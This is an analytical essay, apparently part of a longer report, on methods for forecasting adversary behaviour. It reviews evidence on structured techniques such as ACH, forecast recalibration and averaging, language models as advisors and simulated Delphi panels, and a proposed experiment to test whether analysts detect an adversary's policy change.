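In 2017 Stephen Coulthart reviewed the evidence on 12 structured techniques and judged ACH to be effective. Mandel and colleagues call this conclusion unwarranted because the earlier studies were small, often lacked a suitable control group and almost never measured accuracy. On whether ACH improves probability judgments, Mandel and colleagues have the stronger argument.

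A stronger defense is that the techniques are meant to produce insight, not precise probabilities. RAND found that intelligence publications using the techniques covered a broader range of outcomes, which fits this view. But RAND did not assign the techniques at random. Analysts who chose to use them may already have been more thorough, or may have used them mostly on questions that already had many plausible outcomes. RAND called the results preliminary and recommended controlled experiments.

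The experiments on ACH did not test this defense. Mandel and colleagues told the analysts that there were four tribes, and Karvetski and Mandel supplied both hypotheses. Participants therefore had no chance to think of an explanation that others had missed, which is where a structured technique might help most.

Covering more possibilities is a different goal from calibration. A forecaster who, before every patrol, gives a 10% chance that force will be used can be well calibrated for years without considering drones. A team that has considered drones, a staged incident and a coup may give badly calibrated probabilities for all three, but it is still better prepared in one respect, because it can choose indicators for each. The night before the 2023 attack, Israel's chief of staff listed several small threats but not a mass invasion, so better probabilities for the threats he listed would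 not have helped much.

The two goals can also conflict. Suppose a team lists ten mutually exclusive ways the neighbor might seize the ridge this year and gives each a 5% chance. The team has then implied a 50% chance of a seizure, probably without noticing. The unpacking effect makes this mistake more likely as the list gets longer. The team can guard against it by first estimating the overall chance of a seizure and then dividing that among the ten.

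### Adjusting forecasts afterwards

Mandel and colleagues argue that agencies should pay more attention to what they can do with analysts' probabilities after receiving them. They cite a 2014 study in which David Mandel and Alan Barnes examined real strategic forecasts by intelligence analysts. The forecasts were underconfident, meaning likely events happened more often than the analysts said and unlikely events happened less often. Moving the probabilities further from 50% removed much of the error.

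Mandel and the psychologist Philip Tetlock argue in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* that training analysts only to avoid overconfidence may just make them more timid. An agency needs to know whether its forecasts are overconfident or underconfident before it tries to correct them.

A common correction raises the odds to a power:

new odds = (old odds)^*a*

With *a* = 1.5, a forecast of 70% becomes 78%. The border advisor's 10%, which is odds of 1 to 9, becomes odds of 1 to 27, or about 3.6%.

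*Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (Martin, 2026) used this correction on data from the Good Judgment Project, which won a forecasting tournament that the US government began in 2010. The data contained 694,442 forecasts by 9,480 people on 303 questions. Martin averaged the more recent forecasts on each question, gave more weight to people who had been accurate before and who updated often, and then applied the correction. This method beat both logistic regression and Bayesian networks, which represent how variables depend on one another.

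The result is good evidence for weighted averaging but not for the correction. Martin measured the chance that an event that happened had received a higher forecast than one that did not. The correction never changes the order of two forecasts, so the score would have been the same without it.

Recalibration can also make forecasts worse when an opponent changes. Suppose the advisor's 10% forecast has been underconfident, and the neighbor uses force against only 3.6% of patrols. Correcting the forecast improves the average log score by about 0.03 per patrol. If the neighbor then starts using force against 40% of patrols, the corrected forecast scores an average of 0.37 worse per patrol than the original 10% would have. Each patrol under the new policy cancels the gain from about 12 under the old one. A correction learned from a stable period should therefore be among the first things to suspend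 after a credible alarm.

Averaging has a related weakness. It cancels errors that differ from person to person, but not errors that forecasters share. If nine analysts still believe the adversary is following its old policy and say 10%, and one has noticed the change and says 40%, their average is 13%. Reporting only the average would hide the 40% forecast, which may be the most useful one. The reviewer should see the individual forecasts and ask the analyst who said 40% for their reasons.

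Even so, some evidence from inside government supports pooling. Mandel and colleagues cite a 2018 study of a classified prediction market, in which American analysts' pooled forecasts were substantially more accurate than forecasts made in the usual way on the same questions.

### Structured techniques for language models

A language model can work through an ACH matrix in seconds, which removes the objection that structured techniques take too long. In *Before the Action*, Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such techniques help models think of explanations. They collected 988 cases from sources such as research papers, accident reports and company filings, removed the conclusions, and asked 15 models for hypotheses worth investigating. Each model did this once without help and once with a library of 12 techniques adapted from a handbook for intelligence analysts, including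 ACH and structured brainstorming.

Another language model compared the answers in pairs, and the wins and losses produced a rating for each system, much as in chess. Human experts who judged 1,500 pairs ranked the systems in nearly the same order.

The techniques raised Kimi K2.5's rating by 88 points and lowered Claude Opus 4.6's by almost 60. Weak models did not consistently gain more than strong ones, and the average change across all 15 models was close to zero.

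The published ratings behind that average differ between two groups of fields. In financial analysis, computer failures and accident investigations, where models could submit several hypotheses, the techniques helped 11 of the 15 models, and the average gain was about 25 points. In the three scientific fields, where models submitted only one hypothesis, the techniques hurt 12 of the 15, and the average loss was also about 25 points. A plausible explanation is that the techniques produce a wider range of ideas, which helps only when models can submit more than one.

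The researchers' reading of the models' work supports this. Models using the techniques sometimes developed many lines of reasoning but submitted only a few. A user on the border should therefore ask the advisor for every explanation it considered, including the ones it dropped.

Zhong and colleagues did not ask for probabilities, so their results concern coverage, not calibration. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) measured forecasts, with more than 400 observations for each prompt. Its prompts included one that began with how often similar events happen and one that combined scenario analysis with a premortem. After a correction for the number of prompts tested, none made the models' forecasts significantly better or worse. A prompt built around odds ratios came closest to a significant effect, but it made the forecasts less accurate. Multiplying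 likelihood ratios is mathematically sound, but the model still has to supply sensible ratios. It is safer to have the model estimate each ratio separately and then multiply them in a spreadsheet.

### Panels of simulated experts

In the Delphi method, which dates from the 1950s, experts give separate estimates, read an anonymous summary of one another's reasons and then revise their estimates. A Delphi study takes months. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) replaced the experts with five copies of a language model, each told to play a different specialist.

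The researchers tested calibration by asking the panels how often particular AI agents succeed at cybersecurity tasks, hiding one result at a time and showing the panel the others. On three benchmarks, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by between 4.5 and 6.1 percentage points on average. Predicting the average of the other agents' results would have been off by 12 to 20 points.

To measure calibration, the researchers sorted the predictions into ten bands and compared the average prediction in each band with the actual success rate. The typical gap was between 1.6 and 4.1 points, which is very good. But the panels gave only one round of estimates in this test, so the result does not show that the Delphi procedure helped.

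The panels were much worse at estimating their own uncertainty. Each simulated expert also gave a range of plausible values, but these ranges contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz warn against treating these ranges as confidence intervals.

Discussion could make this problem harder to see. In another part of the study, on ransomware risk, simulated experts running on the same model differed by 2.4 points per question in the first round and by 0.5 points after reading the summary. The two models differed by 4.8 points at first and by 4.4 points afterwards. Experts within a panel therefore agree partly because they run on the same model. To judge how uncertain a forecast is, an organization should compare models from different developers and keep the first-round answers.

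*The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) supports the same conclusion. Three different leading models forecast more accurately after reviewing each other's forecasts, but copies of one model did not. The most natural explanation is that the different models made different errors, although the study did not measure this directly, as *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, points out.

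An AI agent's success rate on a cybersecurity benchmark is easier to predict than a government's behavior, because forecasting the rate does not change it and the agent has no reason to hide its ability. The panels also relied heavily on knowing which agent they were judging, and their estimates lost most of their value when the researchers withheld the names of the agents and benchmarks. On one benchmark, the largest error came when the hidden agent had done better than every agent the panel could see. A neighbor that has changed its policy presents the same difficulty, because its new behavior is not in the record.

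### People who forecast with AI help

In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), 991 people answered six forecasting questions and could consult a language model. One group's assistant was instructed to forecast like "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. A second group's assistant was designed to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar events happen. The control group had an older model that gave no numerical predictions.

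Both groups with the newer assistants were 24% to 28% more accurate than the control group. Surprisingly, the bad assistant helped about as much as the good one. One unusual question strongly affected the results, and without it the gains were 41% for the good assistant and 29% for the bad one. That comparison was unplanned, and six questions are too few to settle whether the good assistant helped more.

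If an overconfident assistant improves forecasts, some of the benefit may come from the facts it supplied or the extra time people spent on each question, rather than from its probabilities. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* notes that the experiment cannot tell these explanations apart. The experiment also dates from early 2024, and models have improved a lot since then. A better model should give better advice, but people may also check that advice less.

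None of these experiments measured accuracy before and after an opponent changed. Massey and Wu's study of people came closest, but their participants watched an urn and had no advisor. The researchers who built game-playing software deliberately changed the opponents but did not test analysts. The Iran war forecasts covered a real change but had no human comparison group. It is therefore still unknown whether any of these methods helps an analyst notice that an adversary model has stopped fitting.

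### Why old wars make poor tests

Language models are trained on text that describes how past wars ended. If a model is given the intelligence from September 1973 and estimates an 85% chance of an Egyptian attack, nobody can tell whether it reasoned well from that intelligence or recalled the attack from its training data.

Changing the names does not keep a model from recognizing the 1973 war, because a canal, a holy day and a recently replaced war minister are enough to identify it. Telling the model to ignore what happened next may not work either. Fischhoff's participants could not ignore the outcome of an obscure war, even though they had only just learned it. Human analysts also know what happened in 1973, so old wars are poor tests of structured techniques as well.

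The choice of evidence also reveals the outcome. Historians mention the Soviet evacuation flights of October 1973 because a war followed, and leave out most other flights that year. Zhong and colleagues faced this problem when they removed the conclusions from finished reports. They used a second AI agent to look for leaks, took most of their cases from 2025 or later, and blocked search results dated after each report or incident. Even so, they do not claim to have recreated exactly what people knew at the time.

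Dates can also mislead, as the leaked news in the Iran study showed. Lorenz and Fritz chose two benchmarks that came out after the training data for their two leading models ended, but an early version of their third benchmark was already public.

A model that always predicts an attack would also get a perfect score on a test made up only of famous surprise attacks. To prevent this, the test would need to include perhaps several hundred crises that ended without an attack, described in as much detail.

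Questions about the future avoid these problems, since nobody knows the answers yet. But real changes of policy are rare, and agreeing on when one occurred may take years. Simulated opponents are less realistic, but the organizers know exactly when each one changed.

### A test with planted changes

The staff exercise with a simulated neighbor could become a controlled experiment. Each analyst would watch 12 simulated neighbors for 50 patrols each. Six of the neighbors would switch from using force against 10% of patrols to using it against 40%, at a random point between the 16th and the 35th patrol. The other six would never change. The analysts would not know how many neighbors change, or when. Before each patrol, they would estimate the probability that the neighbor will use force and say whether they think its policy has changed.

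The organizers would randomly assign three kinds of help:

| Kind of help | Half the analysts get | The other half get |
|---|---|---|
| Advisor | A forecast based on the old policy | The patrol record only |
| Technique | An indicator list with probabilities, prepared beforehand | The same time to think, without a technique |
| Alarm | A message when the cumulative sum crosses its threshold | No message |

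This makes eight groups, from analysts with no help to analysts with all three kinds. Comparing them would show, for example, whether an alarm still helps people who have an indicator list, and whether an advisor that keeps forecasting 10% delays people who would otherwise have noticed the change. The simulation should also produce call-ups, fuel movements and protest notes at known rates, so that analysts have evidence to apply the technique to and the organizers can calculate the best possible forecast.

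Some of the unchanging neighbors should look suspicious. One might respond to larger patrols with more force, as it always has, and another might hold an exercise. Some of the changing neighbors should keep sending polite protest notes. Without such cases, analysts could do well by treating anything unusual as a change.

The first measure is the log score, calculated separately for patrols before a change, patrols after it, and neighbors that never change. An analyst who keeps saying 10% after the change scores about 0.31 worse per patrol than one who knows about it. An analyst who says 40% about a neighbor that has not changed scores about 0.23 worse.

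A simple average of those scores would overrate methods that make people too quick to suspect a change, because half of the simulated neighbors change policy and real governments do so much less often. Suppose a technique improves the score by 0.15 per patrol after a change and worsens it by 0.02 per patrol the rest of the time. It is worth using only if more than about 12% of patrols take place under a changed policy.

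The other two measures are false alarms and detection delay, which the organizers should report together. They also need a rule for analysts who never notice a change, because leaving those analysts out would make the slowest group look fast. The results should therefore state what share of changes each group caught within, say, 15 patrols.

The test would need more people than most of the ACH experiments had. If each analyst's average delay typically differs from the group's by about four and a half patrols, roughly 150 analysts would give a good chance of detecting a two-patrol difference between those with an alarm and those without. Finding out whether two kinds of help work better together than separately would take about 600. Intelligence agencies are unlikely to release that many analysts for a day, so a first round could use students, with a smaller group of analysts to check whether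 both groups respond in the same way.

The organizers could use the same data to test averaging, by averaging the forecasts of three analysts at a time and seeing whether the result reacts to a change faster or more slowly than a typical individual's forecast.

All analysts with an advisor should give their own forecast before seeing the advisor's, or the organizers should randomize which comes first. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, an experiment with trainee teachers, suggests that the order matters. When the AI's advice was misleading, teachers who saw it first had 42% lower odds of a correct final answer than teachers without AI, while those who judged first did about as well as teachers without AI. Those who judged first were also overconfident by 17 points, compared with 32 for those who saw the advice first.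 The comparison with unaided teachers is approximate because the groups followed somewhat different procedures, and the results may not carry over to forecasting because the teachers were judging classroom scenarios.

Analysts in the border test would know that a neighbor might change, so they would probably notice a change sooner than people who have watched a quiet border for years. An agency could get a more realistic result by hiding one change in a training exercise that lasts several months, but it would then learn only one detection delay from each participant.
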